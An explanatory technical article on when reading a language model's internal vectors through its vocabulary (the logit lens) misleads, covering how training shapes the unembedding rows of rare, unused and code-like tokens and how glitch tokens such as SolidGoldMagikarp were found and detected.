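# When reading a language model's internal vectors as words misleads: repurposed, under-trained and code-like tokens

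## Reading a model's internal vectors as words

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. In between, it works only with vectors, which are ordered lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model uses a matrix to convert its last vector into scores for words. Vocabulary projection is a family of methods that interpret other vectors in the network by multiplying them by this same matrix and listing the words with the highest scores. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its output.

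*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example. If a vector's top words are *pancakes*, *coffee* and *bread*, a researcher infers that the vector encodes something about breakfast. This inference is reasonable as long as each word describes what its vocabulary entry does inside the model. The list misleads when a word in the vocabulary hardly occurred in training, or when later training gave its entry an unrelated function.

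### Tokens and their strings

Language models process text as tokens. Each token is an entry in a fixed list, the model's vocabulary, and consists of an index (a whole number) and a string (a piece of text). A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into these strings and passes their indices to the network. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer ones take several. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

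Many tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes. It repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring entries that occurs most often in a sample of text and adds the merged pair as a new entry, until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance. That size ranges from about 50,000 entries for OpenAI's GPT-2 to more than 250,000 for the multilingual model BLOOM (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*).

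Since merging depends only on frequency, the vocabulary includes any string that appeared often enough in the sample: words, fragments of words, usernames, lines of source code. The developers fix this vocabulary before they train the network, possibly on different text. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how loosely the vocabulary and the network are coupled. It used a single tokenizer, fitted to neuroscience publications, for models that processed text forwards, backwards and in a scrambled order.

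### From hidden state to probabilities

When a token enters the network, the model looks up its index in the input embedding matrix W_E, which has one row per token, and takes that row as its starting vector. In the largest version of GPT-2 the vector has 1,600 numbers. It then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both add their result to the vector and leave the old value in the sum. Belrose and colleagues write the step as

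h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the hidden state, meaning the vector at layer ℓ and one text position, and F_ℓ(h_ℓ) is what the layer adds. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

Three operations turn the last hidden state into a prediction. A normalisation step brings the vector to a standard size and multiplies each of its coordinates by a learned factor. (GPT-2's version also subtracts the average of the coordinates first.) The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row u_i for each token i. This gives every token a score, its logit:

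z_i = u_i · norm(h)

The dot product is large when the row and the normalised hidden state point in similar directions, and for a given angle it grows with the length of the row. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The model computes this next-token distribution at every position of the input, not only the last.

Some models use the same matrix for input and output, a practice known as weight tying. This saves a large share of the parameters in small models. In the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, a research model that keeps the two matrices separate, they make up more than 73% of all parameters, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026). At 2.8 billion parameters, their share is about 9%. GPT-2 ties its matrices, and *Kronecker Embeddings*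 (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as more recent cases. Larger models tend to use separate matrices. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie theirs, while those with 8 billion or more keep them separate, as do Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3.

In a model with separate input and output matrices, each token has two vectors, and the two have little in common. Lopardo and colleagues compared them in a version of the open model OLMo-1B and found an average cosine similarity of 0.012, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Even after they fitted the best linear map from one matrix to the other, the average was only 0.574. *Representational Capacity* (2026) likewise found the two vectors largely orthogonal in several models. A projection through W_U therefore shows which tokens a vector would promote as output, not which input tokens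 it resembles.

When a model ties its input and output matrices, the shared matrix resembles an output matrix more than an input matrix. After linear alignment, the shared matrix of a tied OLMo-1B had a similarity of 0.719 to the output matrix of its untied counterpart and 0.525 to the input matrix. The two models were trained on different versions of the same dataset, so the comparison is imperfect, but the GPT-Neo and Pythia models showed the same ordering. Whether or not a model ties its matrices, then, the directions of the rows used in vocabulary projection come mostly from training to predict the next token.

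### The logit lens

The best-known form of vocabulary projection dates from 2020, when a blogger writing as nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*. The post's idea was to take a hidden state from the middle of the network and treat it as if it were the last one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

*LogitLens4LLMs* (2025), which extends the tool to newer models, uses this form, with the model's own final normalisation. Other versions leave the normalisation out, and the post applied it without the learned factors. Those factors can change which token comes first, while dividing a vector by its size does not affect the order of the tokens.

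Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the model computes its output by unembedding the sum of h_ℓ and everything later layers add. Belrose and colleagues show that the logit lens formula omits those later additions, so it gives the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing.

In GPT-2 the results looked surprisingly sensible. The post ran the 48-layer version on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3 and printed the top token at each layer. In very early layers the top token was often nonsense, such as the recurring "Garland". Somewhat later layers gave tokens of the right part of speech or register, then better candidates, and the top token often matched the final one well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" in the middle layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. After "model with 175", it was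 "million" in the middle layers and a comma by the end, though the right continuation was "billion".

In one test in the post, the input was a sentence about the word "plasma", followed by a repeat of the sentence that stopped just before "plasma". GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, but it ranked poorly in the logit lens until the very last layers. The information must have been somewhere in the network all along, since the model copied the word in the end, but the lens did not show it. nostalgebraist therefore presented the method as a partial view of what the hidden states contain.

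Six years later, the method is in routine use. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers and treats vocabulary projection as one of six main ways to find where a model does something. At least a dozen of those papers use it as their primary method, not counting studies that use it as a secondary check. Researchers apply it to hidden states, to the outputs of single attention heads, to the value vectors that feed-forward neurons add to the residual stream, and to the features extracted by sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that split a hidden state into simpler components). *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to images, using the top tokens for a patch to describe what the patch shows.

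Reading internal vectors as words is popular largely because it requires little setup. Zhang and colleagues point out that it needs only the hidden states and the unembedding matrix, with no labelled data or separately trained classifier. The output is also easy to read, which has widened the audience. Lincroft and colleagues built a tool that shows top tokens to people with no background in machine learning, who drag the tokens from one cell of a grid to another. Rai and colleagues describe work that gives the list of top tokens to a second language model and prompts it to write an explanation based on them.

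### Two assumptions

An interpretation of this kind rests on two separate assumptions, and the literature has paid far more attention to one of them.

The familiar assumption is that earlier layers represent things along the same directions as the final hidden states, which W_U was trained on. *U-Space* (2026) describes this as treating all the remaining layers as the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. The original post described a hypothetical network that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way and allows for the rotation in its later steps. No information would be lost, but the logit lens would return garbage.

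The post gave two reasons why real transformers tend not to do this. Layers add to the residual stream, so leaving a direction alone is the easiest thing for them to learn. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. The strength of this tendency varies from model to model. For example, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and a small version of Meta's OPT, the lens's top token was often the input token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the mismatch of formats a critical limitation of the method, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from 2026, attributes unreadable results in early layers to it. Researchers have responded with learned or computed maps that convert a hidden state to the output layer's coordinates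 before the projection.

The other assumption is that each token's string describes the token's role in the model. A better map doesn't make this assumption more likely to hold, because every such method ends by looking up the top indices in the same table of strings.

That table lies outside the network. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) defines a text-producing model as two parts, a model over sequences of tokens and a decoding function that turns those sequences into characters. The hidden states, the unembedding rows and the logits all belong to the first part. If someone shuffled the table, giving every index the string of some other index, and then fed the network the same sequence of indices as before, all the hidden states, logits and probabilities would stay the same, but the printed top-token list would be completely different.

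A toy vocabulary of three tokens shows how a vector's reading depends on which string is assigned to each unembedding row. The rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and their strings are *coffee*, *tractor* and *Tuesday*. Ignoring normalisation, the vector (2, 1) gives logits of 2, 1 and −2, which the softmax converts to probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the vector reads as *coffee*. If the strings are reassigned to the same rows in the order *tractor*, *Tuesday*, *coffee*, each row keeps its probability, but the vector now reads as *tractor* and *coffee* is the least likely token.

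*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) includes a related lemma. If we relabel the tokens and reorder the rows of the input and output matrices to match, the new model gives every relabeled sequence the same probability that the old model gave the original. The proof sketch relies on the attention and feed-forward blocks receiving neither a token's index nor its string. The paper uses the lemma in an argument about text in reverse order, but the lemma also shows that the network's computation does not depend on the tokens' names.

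The original strings are the right ones in some sense, since shuffling the table would turn the model's output into gibberish. During training, the tokenizer used the original table to turn text into indices, so the index for *coffee* appeared wherever people had written "coffee", and training shaped its rows to fit those uses. A token's string is therefore a record of the text in which the token occurred. If the token occurred millions of times and nothing altered its use afterwards, the string is good evidence of what the token does.

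Even then, the reader often has to guess what a fragment of a word or number stands for. At a workshop held by Lincroft and colleagues, a philosophy student gave a model the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress" followed by "pilot:". The token *steward* ranked highly in several intermediate layers, and the top token in the final layer was *co*, presumably the beginning of "copilot". *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) projects the vectors of models that reason without writing text, and counts a number that spans several tokens as found if its first non-zero token appears. These guesses are sensible, but they depend on the fragment having its ordinary use.

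The label assumption fails outright when a token has little or no ordinary use, or has acquired a different one. An under-trained token appears rarely or never in the network's training text. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary includes *SolidGoldMagikarp*, the name of a Reddit user. If a name like this is common in the text used to build the tokenizer but nearly absent from the training text, its row reflects almost nothing about the name.

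Code-like tokens have strings from source code or markup. *EndGlobalSection*, for instance, closes a block in the project files of Microsoft's Visual Studio. If such a token appeared often in the code used for training, its string is a fair guide to vectors that deal with code. But the string explains very little when the token tops the list for a vector taken from the middle of a French poem.

Repurposed tokens have a new meaning unrelated to their string. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, can repurpose tokens, as when developers of a robot model make rarely used tokens stand for arm movements. A prompt can do the same without any training, for example by stating that *apple* marks a negative film review and *chair* a positive one. The model's weights, including its unembedding rows, do not change, but within that text *apple* has a meaning that neither its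 string nor its training history would suggest.

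## Where training leaves the vectors of rare and unused tokens

Each unembedding row starts as a list of small random numbers. Training adjusts every row at every step, including those of tokens that never appear in the text. A common token's row comes to reflect the contexts in which the token occurs, while the rows of unused tokens all move in much the same direction, whatever their strings are.

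### The gradient for one row

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. At one position in the text, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is t, then

L = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative with respect to a logit z_i is p_i − y_i, where y_i is 1 if token i came next and 0 otherwise. Since z_i = u_i · h (with h now short for the normalised final hidden state), the gradient for the token's row is

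∂L/∂u_i = (p_i − y_i) h

Gradient descent, the simplest training rule, multiplies this gradient by a small learning rate η and subtracts the result:

u_i ← u_i + η (y_i − p_i) h

The row of the token that came next therefore moves towards the hidden state h by η(1 − p_i)h, while every other row in the vocabulary moves away from h by ηp_i h.

In the toy vocabulary of *coffee*, *tractor* and *Tuesday*, the hidden state (2, 1) gave probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Suppose the next token is *coffee* and the learning rate is 0.1. The row for *coffee* moves by about 0.028 × (2, 1), the row for *tractor* by −0.027 × (2, 1), and the row for *Tuesday* by only −0.001 × (2, 1). All three rows move parallel to (2, 1), and their movements add up to zero.

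### Why unused tokens share a direction

The row of a token that never comes next is never pulled towards anything. After T steps of gradient descent it is

u_i(T) = u_i(0) − η Σ_t p_i(t) h(t)

Hidden states from different contexts point in different directions, and these differences partly cancel in the sum. The part they share, roughly their average, builds up, so the row drifts away from the average final hidden state. Every other unused token's row is updated with the same hidden states in the same order, and only its random starting values and the token's probabilities differ. The rows of unused tokens therefore drift in the same direction, which can be called the common direction.

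Under plain gradient descent, this drift slows over time. An untrained model with GPT-2's vocabulary gives each token a probability of about 1 in 50,000. As an unused token's row moves away from the typical hidden state, its logit falls and its probability shrinks, which makes each later update smaller. If everything else stays fixed, the logit falls with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of one unit takes about 2.7 times as much training in total.

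Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, proved a stronger result for a token that never appears, holding all other parameters fixed. They call a vector a uniformly negative direction if its dot product with every hidden state is negative. If such a direction exists, the best row for the token is infinitely long, because moving the row further along that direction always lowers the loss. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex region that contains them all) does not contain the origin.

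They also argued that transformers almost always meet this condition, because the final normalisation step adds a learned constant vector to every hidden state. Many newer models use a normalisation without that constant, so this part of the argument does not cover them. But an average hidden state that is not close to zero is enough to cause a shared drift, even if the hidden states do not all lie on one side of the origin.

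The rest of the network also adapts. Land and Bartolo (2024) suggest in *Fishing for Magikarp* that the common direction works like a learned constant, present in both the residual stream and the rows of unused tokens. It lets the model reliably give very negative logits to tokens that are never correct.

Google's Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, 99 of which its developers deliberately left unused. *To See the Unseen* (2026) compared the vectors of these 99 tokens with those of 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens. The unused tokens' vectors were more similar to one another at all four model sizes, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and the effect was stronger in models with shorter vectors.

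### From a narrow cone to a shared shift

Gao and colleagues noticed the crowding in a translation model. They trained a standard transformer on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, with a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens and tied input and output matrices. When they projected the token vectors onto two dimensions, the vectors formed a narrow cone, and almost every pair had a positive cosine similarity. Vectors from Word2Vec, an older method for learning word vectors, spread out around the origin. They called the problem representation degeneration. The more general term for vectors that crowd into some directions and leave others empty is anisotropy.

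Their explanation for absent tokens also applies to rare ones. Most of the training text contains neither of two rare tokens, so nearly all the updates to their rows come from the same passages and push both rows in the same direction. The best positions for the two rows are then close together, even if the words are unrelated. Penalizing similarity between rows spread them out and raised the English-to-German translation score from 27.30 to 28.38 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

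Biś, Podkorytov and Liu revised this account in *Too Much in Common* (2021). According to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026), Biś and colleagues showed that the rows spread almost evenly around their own centre, but that this centre lies away from the origin. Seen from the origin, the rows therefore appear to form a narrow cone, and cosine similarity makes them look alike because it measures angles at the origin. Biś and colleagues attributed the shift to each hidden state pushing away every row except one, which they called the common enemy effect.

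Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested which rows start the process. They trained a six-layer transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and divided the vocabulary into frequent, medium and rare tokens (30%, 50% and 20%). To measure how evenly the rows spread, they used

I(W) = min_a Z(a) / max_a Z(a), where Z(a) = Σ_i exp(u_i · a)

and a runs over the main axes of the matrix of rows. A score of 1 means the rows favour none of these directions, and a score near 0 means they crowd strongly to one side.

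With ordinary training, the score was 0.293, where a higher score means the rows are more spread out. When the researchers froze the rare tokens' rows at their random starting values, it rose to 0.739. The frequent tokens' rows also spread out, and their score rose from 0.426 to 0.840. When they unfroze the rare rows partway through training, those rows crowded together first and the frequent ones followed.

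Freezing the rows of rare tokens doesn't solve the problem, because training can't improve a frozen row. With freezing, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on rare tokens rose from 814 to 3,018. Yu and colleagues therefore split the gradient of a rare token's row into three parts: the pull from contexts where that token came next, the push from contexts where another rare token came next, and the push from contexts where a non-rare token came next. The crowding came mainly from the last of these.

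The proposed remedy, adaptive gradient gating, weakens this push for tokens that have rarely appeared in recent training. In a further experiment, it raised the evenness score from 0.377 to 0.813 and cut perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. The text the model generated also contained 345 different rare tokens instead of 91, compared with 300 in the human text.

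### The optimiser's part

The common enemy effect leaves something unexplained. A hidden state repels tens of thousands of rows and attracts only one, but each repulsion is proportional to a small probability. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that the two sides balance exactly. Because the probabilities sum to one,

Σ_i (p_i − y_i) h = (1 − 1) h = 0

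So the average row can't move under plain gradient descent. Unused rows still drift away from the average hidden state, but other rows move in the opposite direction and cancel out the drift.

Most language models, however, train with an optimiser called Adam. For every number in the matrix, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then takes the step

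−η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division brings large and small gradients to a similar scale, and this breaks the balance between rows.

On Adam's first step, m is the gradient and √v is its absolute size, so every number moves up or down by the full learning rate. In the toy vocabulary, with a learning rate of 0.1, the row for *coffee* moves by (0.1, 0.1), while the rows for *tractor* and *Tuesday* move by (−0.1, −0.1). *Tuesday* moves as far as *coffee* even though its probability was only about 1%. The average of the rows moves by about (−0.03, −0.03), away from the hidden state.

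Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that, over a whole training run, v is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs. Since Adam divides by the square root of v, a token that is 10,000 times rarer has an effective learning rate about 100 times higher. Adam also offsets much of the slowdown in the drift, because as an unused token's probability shrinks, its gradients and the number Adam divides them by shrink together. This lasts until the gradients are so small that ε dominates the divisor.

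To test the explanation, they trained pairs of models with tied matrices that differed only in the optimiser. One model in each pair used Adam, and the other used their variant, Coupled Adam, which replaces the separate values of v for different tokens with their average over the vocabulary, so that all rows have the same effective learning rate. For four of the 13 pairs, the table gives the evenness score I(W) and the length of the average row as a share of the typical row's length.

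| Model and training data | Evenness, Adam | Evenness, Coupled Adam | Average row, Adam | Average row, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 760 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 105 billion tokens | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 2.6 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

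Adam causes most of the shift in these models. Some of the shift remains in the larger models even with Coupled Adam. The researchers suspect that weight tying causes this remainder, but they did not test it. The result also fits the freezing experiments of Yu and colleagues, in which Adam would have scaled up the tiny gradients of rare rows.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) gives the same account of the drift and suggests that it may be a reason why logits grow larger with longer training or higher learning rates.

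A shift that all rows share does not affect a top-token list. Adding the same vector c to every row adds the same number, c · h, to every logit, so neither the ranking nor the softmax probabilities change. To remedy unstable training, Stollenwerk and colleagues subtract the average row from every row after each step, which therefore leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The subtraction also preserves the distance between the rows of rare tokens and those of common ones, and that distance can distort a reading.

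### Crowding without rare tokens

Rare tokens are not the only source of anisotropy in transformers. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) examines models that read and predict single characters or bytes, where the vocabulary has few or no rare entries. All of these models still had clearly anisotropic hidden states in at least one layer, and those that used only characters or bytes seemed to be more anisotropic than models with ordinary tokens.

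The same was true of speech models, where the average cosine similarity between hidden states was at least 0.2 in every layer of every model. Vision transformers varied, and two showed little or no crowding. Most image models built on convolutions, which have no attention blocks, were close to isotropic. Even an untrained transformer block made its inputs slightly more similar to one another. During training, the vectors that attention compares also drifted along shared directions, which helps attention concentrate on a few positions.

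These measurements concern hidden states, whereas Gao, Yu and Stollenwerk and their colleagues measured the rows of the token matrix. The findings are compatible, and the first may help to explain the second. Unused rows drift away from the average of the final hidden states, so they can drift together only if that average is sizeable. If attention itself tends to give hidden states a shared component, the average would be sizeable even if every token were common.

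### Input rows, weight decay and tying

When a model keeps its input and output matrices separate, an unused token's input row gets no gradient, unlike its output row. The model looks up an input row only when its token appears in the text, so the gradient for an absent token's row is exactly zero.

The row can still change only through weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks weights by a small fraction at every step. If that fraction is one part in 10,000, the row keeps about 37% of its length after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 100,000. Without weight decay, the row keeps its initial values.

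Land and Bartolo found that in version 1 of the open model OLMo, which was trained without weight decay, the input rows of unused tokens did not shrink towards zero. In version 1.7, which was trained with weight decay, the lengths of these rows ended up close to zero. In the Pythia models, the unused rows are short but not close to zero, because the training code decays only the weights used in a given step.

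Weight decay shrinks the random starting values of an unused token's unembedding row, while training keeps pushing the row away from the average hidden state. Over time, the shift that unused rows share should therefore make up more and more of the row. Weight decay also stops the row from growing without limit, but it does not remove the shared shift, and Stollenwerk and colleagues found that it made training only slightly more stable.

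In an untied model, a token can have a well-trained input row and an unembedding row that looks unused. For example, developers often put a special marker at the start of each document. If the model never has to predict the marker, its unembedding row is trained in the same way as the row of a token that never appears in the data, however often the marker appears as input.

When the input and output matrices are tied, each token has a single row that serves both. A token that never appears in training gets no gradient from the input side, so only the output side moves its row. The row drifts in the same direction as those of other unused tokens, rather than shrinking to zero or staying where it started. If someone later types that token, the network starts from a vector much like that of any other unused token, which is one reason such tokens can produce erratic behaviour.

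For tokens that do appear, both the input and output sides contribute, but the output side contributes more. Lopardo and colleagues tracked the gradients during the first 1,000 training steps of a tied OLMo-1B and found that about 70% of the total signal came from the output side. In the untied version, which has separate input and output matrices, the output rows also changed direction more. After 20,000 steps, their cosine similarity with their starting values was about 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the input rows.

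### What a rare token's row encodes

An unembedding row is the sum of its random starting values, pulls towards the contexts where its token came next, and pushes away from all other contexts. Only the pulls reflect how people use the token's string. A token that came next five times has only five pulls, compared with a million for a word that came next a million times. It shares its pushes from the rest of the training text with all the other rare tokens.

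The row of a rare token therefore mostly encodes that the token is rare. Land and Bartolo could check this in OLMo v1.7 because its developers provided token counts for the training data. They averaged the unembedding rows of known unused tokens and measured how much every other row differed in direction from that average. This distance correlated strongly with how often a token appeared in the training data, across ten orders of magnitude, and is now used to find under-trained tokens.

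The vectors of rare tokens can also represent meaning poorly. Zhang, Li and Okumura (2024), in *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, examined the input vectors of BART, a different type of model that reads a whole text before writing a new one. Most of the nearest neighbours of its rare token *everlasting* were unrelated to the word's meaning. Removing the average vector and the ten dominant directions spread BART's vectors out somewhat more evenly, but the model did no better at summarising texts. This correction only removes what the vectors share, so it can't add information from contexts that were missing from training.

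The relationship between a row's length and its token's frequency is less clear. In the models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with ordinary Adam, rarer tokens tended to have longer rows, and the correlation between length and frequency ranged from −0.41 to −0.66. Lopardo and colleagues plotted the unembedding rows of OLMo-1B after 10,000 steps and found that length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. The two results may be partly compatible, since a correlation with raw frequency depends heavily on the few most common tokens, and among those OLMo-1B's rows also get shorter as frequency rises. Even so, it isn't safe to infer from a token's rarity that its row is long or that it is short.

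Further training can give an unused token a meaning, though it may take longer. *To See the Unseen* fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on logic problems that used 80 tokens as symbols. The model reached 90% accuracy after about 500 steps when the symbols were English adjectives or letters. It took about 5,000 steps when they were unused tokens, possibly because their vectors were hard to tell apart at the start.

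## Glitch tokens and how under-trained tokens are found

Under-trained tokens first drew wide attention for their effects in prompts in early 2023, when people asked ChatGPT to repeat the string *SolidGoldMagikarp* and it replied with the word "distribute". Researchers have since developed several ways to find such tokens. These methods measure different things, and only some show whether it is safe to read a token's unembedding row as a word.

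### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) came across these tokens by accident. Their post *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* describes a method for finding prompts that make a model produce a chosen word. While working on it, they sorted GPT's token vectors into groups of near neighbours. Most groups made sense, but the token nearest to a group's centre was often one of the same few odd strings, including *SolidGoldMagikarp*, *TheNitromeFan* and *cloneembedreportprint*.

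Many of these tokens were among the closest to the average of all the token vectors. The post shows this for GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer but keeps its input and output matrices separate. In the largest GPT-2, which ties them, the odd tokens tended to be as far from the average as possible. Weight tying would explain the difference, because the output side moves an unused token's input vector only in a tied model. A commenter on the post gave much the same explanation.

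Rumbelow and Watkins asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens to see how many were affected. A few thousand seemed to fail, and they gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problem tokens. They described about 133 of these as "truly weird" and the other 241 as "merely confused".

GPT-3 responded to the weird tokens by saying that it could not hear the user, producing an unrelated word, or spelling out letters unrelated to the string. When asked to repeat *StreamerBot*, it answered "You're a jerk." Some answers changed from one attempt to the next even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token. The post's guess was that several tokens had nearly equal logits, so tiny rounding errors determined which one was picked.

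The confused tokens were mostly pieces of familiar words. ChatGPT repeated *bsite* as "website" and *ysics* as "physics". It had evidently learned which word each piece belongs to, so although these tokens failed the test, their strings are still a fair guide to their meaning.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that glitch tokens arose because OpenAI built the tokenizer from scraped web content but trained the models on more carefully selected text. Strings such as *BuyableInstoreAndOnline* and *SpaceEngineers* look like they come from online shops and game logs, which OpenAI may have left out of the training text.

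In comments on the LessWrong copy of *SolidGoldMagikarp*, readers traced several of the names to users of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. These included *SolidGoldMagikarp*, *TheNitromeFan* and *Smartstocks*. The most active users had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. Their names would be very frequent in raw Reddit data, but counting comments are an obvious thing to filter out before training a model.

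ChatGPT repeated *TheNitromeFan* as "182" and, for a time, *Smartstocks* as "406". One commenter suggested that the model treated these names as numbers because the little text it had seen containing them was full of numbers. Nobody in the discussion tested this. If the suggestion is right, the tokens function more like numbers in the model, even though their strings are usernames.

### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

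Testing every token with a prompt is slow, and a strange answer does not prove that the token was rare in training. Land and Bartolo developed a faster method that uses the model's weights to select candidates and then tests only those.

They start with the tokenizer alone. For each token, they look up its string and run the tokenizer on that string. If this doesn't return the original token, they class the token as unreachable, because ordinary text can't produce it. They also set aside tokens that contain only part of a character (many characters take up several bytes) and special tokens, such as the markers for the start and end of a document.

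The next step needs some tokens that certainly never occurred in training. Many models have them, because developers reserve entries for later use or add extra rows to bring the matrix to a convenient size. GPT-J, for example, has 143 dummy tokens of this kind. Land and Bartolo average the unembedding rows of the known unused tokens to get a reference row r, then calculate every other token's cosine distance from it:

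d_i = 1 − (u_i · r) / (|u_i| |r|)

Training pushes all unused rows in a common direction, so a small distance from r suggests that the token was rare. For example, if r is (−2, −1), a token with the row (−1.9, −0.8) has a distance of about 0.002, while the *coffee* row from the toy vocabulary, (1, 0), has a distance of 1.89.

In models with separate input and output embedding matrices, an input embedding with a very small norm is a second sign that a token was rare in training, provided the developers applied weight decay to the input embeddings.

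Land and Bartolo then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three prompts designed to make the model repeat the token. They count a token as confirmed as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% in all three. This standard is strict because the model may fail to repeat a token and still give it a probability of 10% or 20%.

A repetition test on the whole vocabulary of OLMo v1.7 showed how much the 2% limit misses. Of the 49,575 tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 top candidates, so testing only 2% of the vocabulary would have found about 92% of the failures. But 818 of the candidates passed, so an unembedding row that resembles an unused one doesn't prove that the model can't produce the token.

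In most of the models studied, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary failed the test. Llama 2 7B had about 20 confirmed tokens, while Llama 3 8B, with a vocabulary four times as large, had more than 500. The first Gemma models share a tokenizer, but the 2-billion-parameter version had more than 3,000 confirmed tokens and the 7-billion-parameter version had about 800. A list of suspect tokens from one model is therefore not reliable for another, even if both have the same vocabulary.

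*MUTANT* (2025), which designs tokenizers for Indian languages, also used a reference row to find under-trained tokens. It added dummy tokens to small Llama models before training, then searched for the tokens whose vectors were closest to the dummies' average. A standard byte-pair tokenizer produced many more tokens near that average than one that used the last 10% of its vocabulary for sequences of several words.

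### Where code-like tokens and fragments come from

Source code repeats itself far more than prose does. A single project can use the same long variable name thousands of times, and byte-pair encoding counts how often a pair of entries occurs, not how many projects use it. Land and Bartolo traced some of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a code model with public tokenizer data, to single documents.

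Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) give an extreme example from the same tokenizer in *From Where Words Come*. Token 48263 seems to be a variable or function name based on the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum dolor", with *ipsum* misspelled as "ipum". The typo would make the token useless even to another programmer who used the same placeholder. The tokenizer built this token from smaller ones that are also in the vocabulary, and many of those are under-trained too.

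They then took the 2% of tokens that looked most under-trained in each of three code models and sorted them by type. The table shows the main types as a share of these tokens in each model.

| Type of token | Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | CodeGemma 7B | StarCoder2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Latin words or characters | 92.9% | 60.9% | 2.6% |
| Names of variables or functions, whole or partial | 0.1% | 1.2% | 44.0% |
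| Latin words in capitals | 0.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Other Latin words | 2.2% | 9.5% | 24.7% |
| Punctuation | 4.1% | 10.2% | 12.2% |

StarCoder2 has only about 49,000 tokens, most of them for code and English. Qwen and CodeGemma have much larger, multilingual vocabularies, and their suspect tokens are mainly in non-Latin scripts. Someone who checks a top-token list only for strings that look like code would therefore miss most of the suspect tokens in those two models.

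Chizhov and colleagues also trained their own tokenizer so they could count the projects behind each merge. Tokens from a single project appeared within the first 5,000 merges. *PHPFHIR*, for instance, came from a project called FHIR, and *chordie* from one called guitartools. When they trained a tokenizer on Java code and skipped any merge found in fewer than 20 projects, the number of tokens used in new code rose from 19,585 to 20,741.

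Fragments are left over because byte-pair encoding keeps the shorter entries that it merges into longer ones. In GPT-2, *oreAndOnline*, *InstoreAndOnline* and *BuyableInstoreAndOnline* have consecutive indices, 40240 to 40242, because each was a step towards the next. The tokenizer uses the longest token wherever it can, so it uses the shorter ones only when their text appears outside the longest string, which almost never happens.

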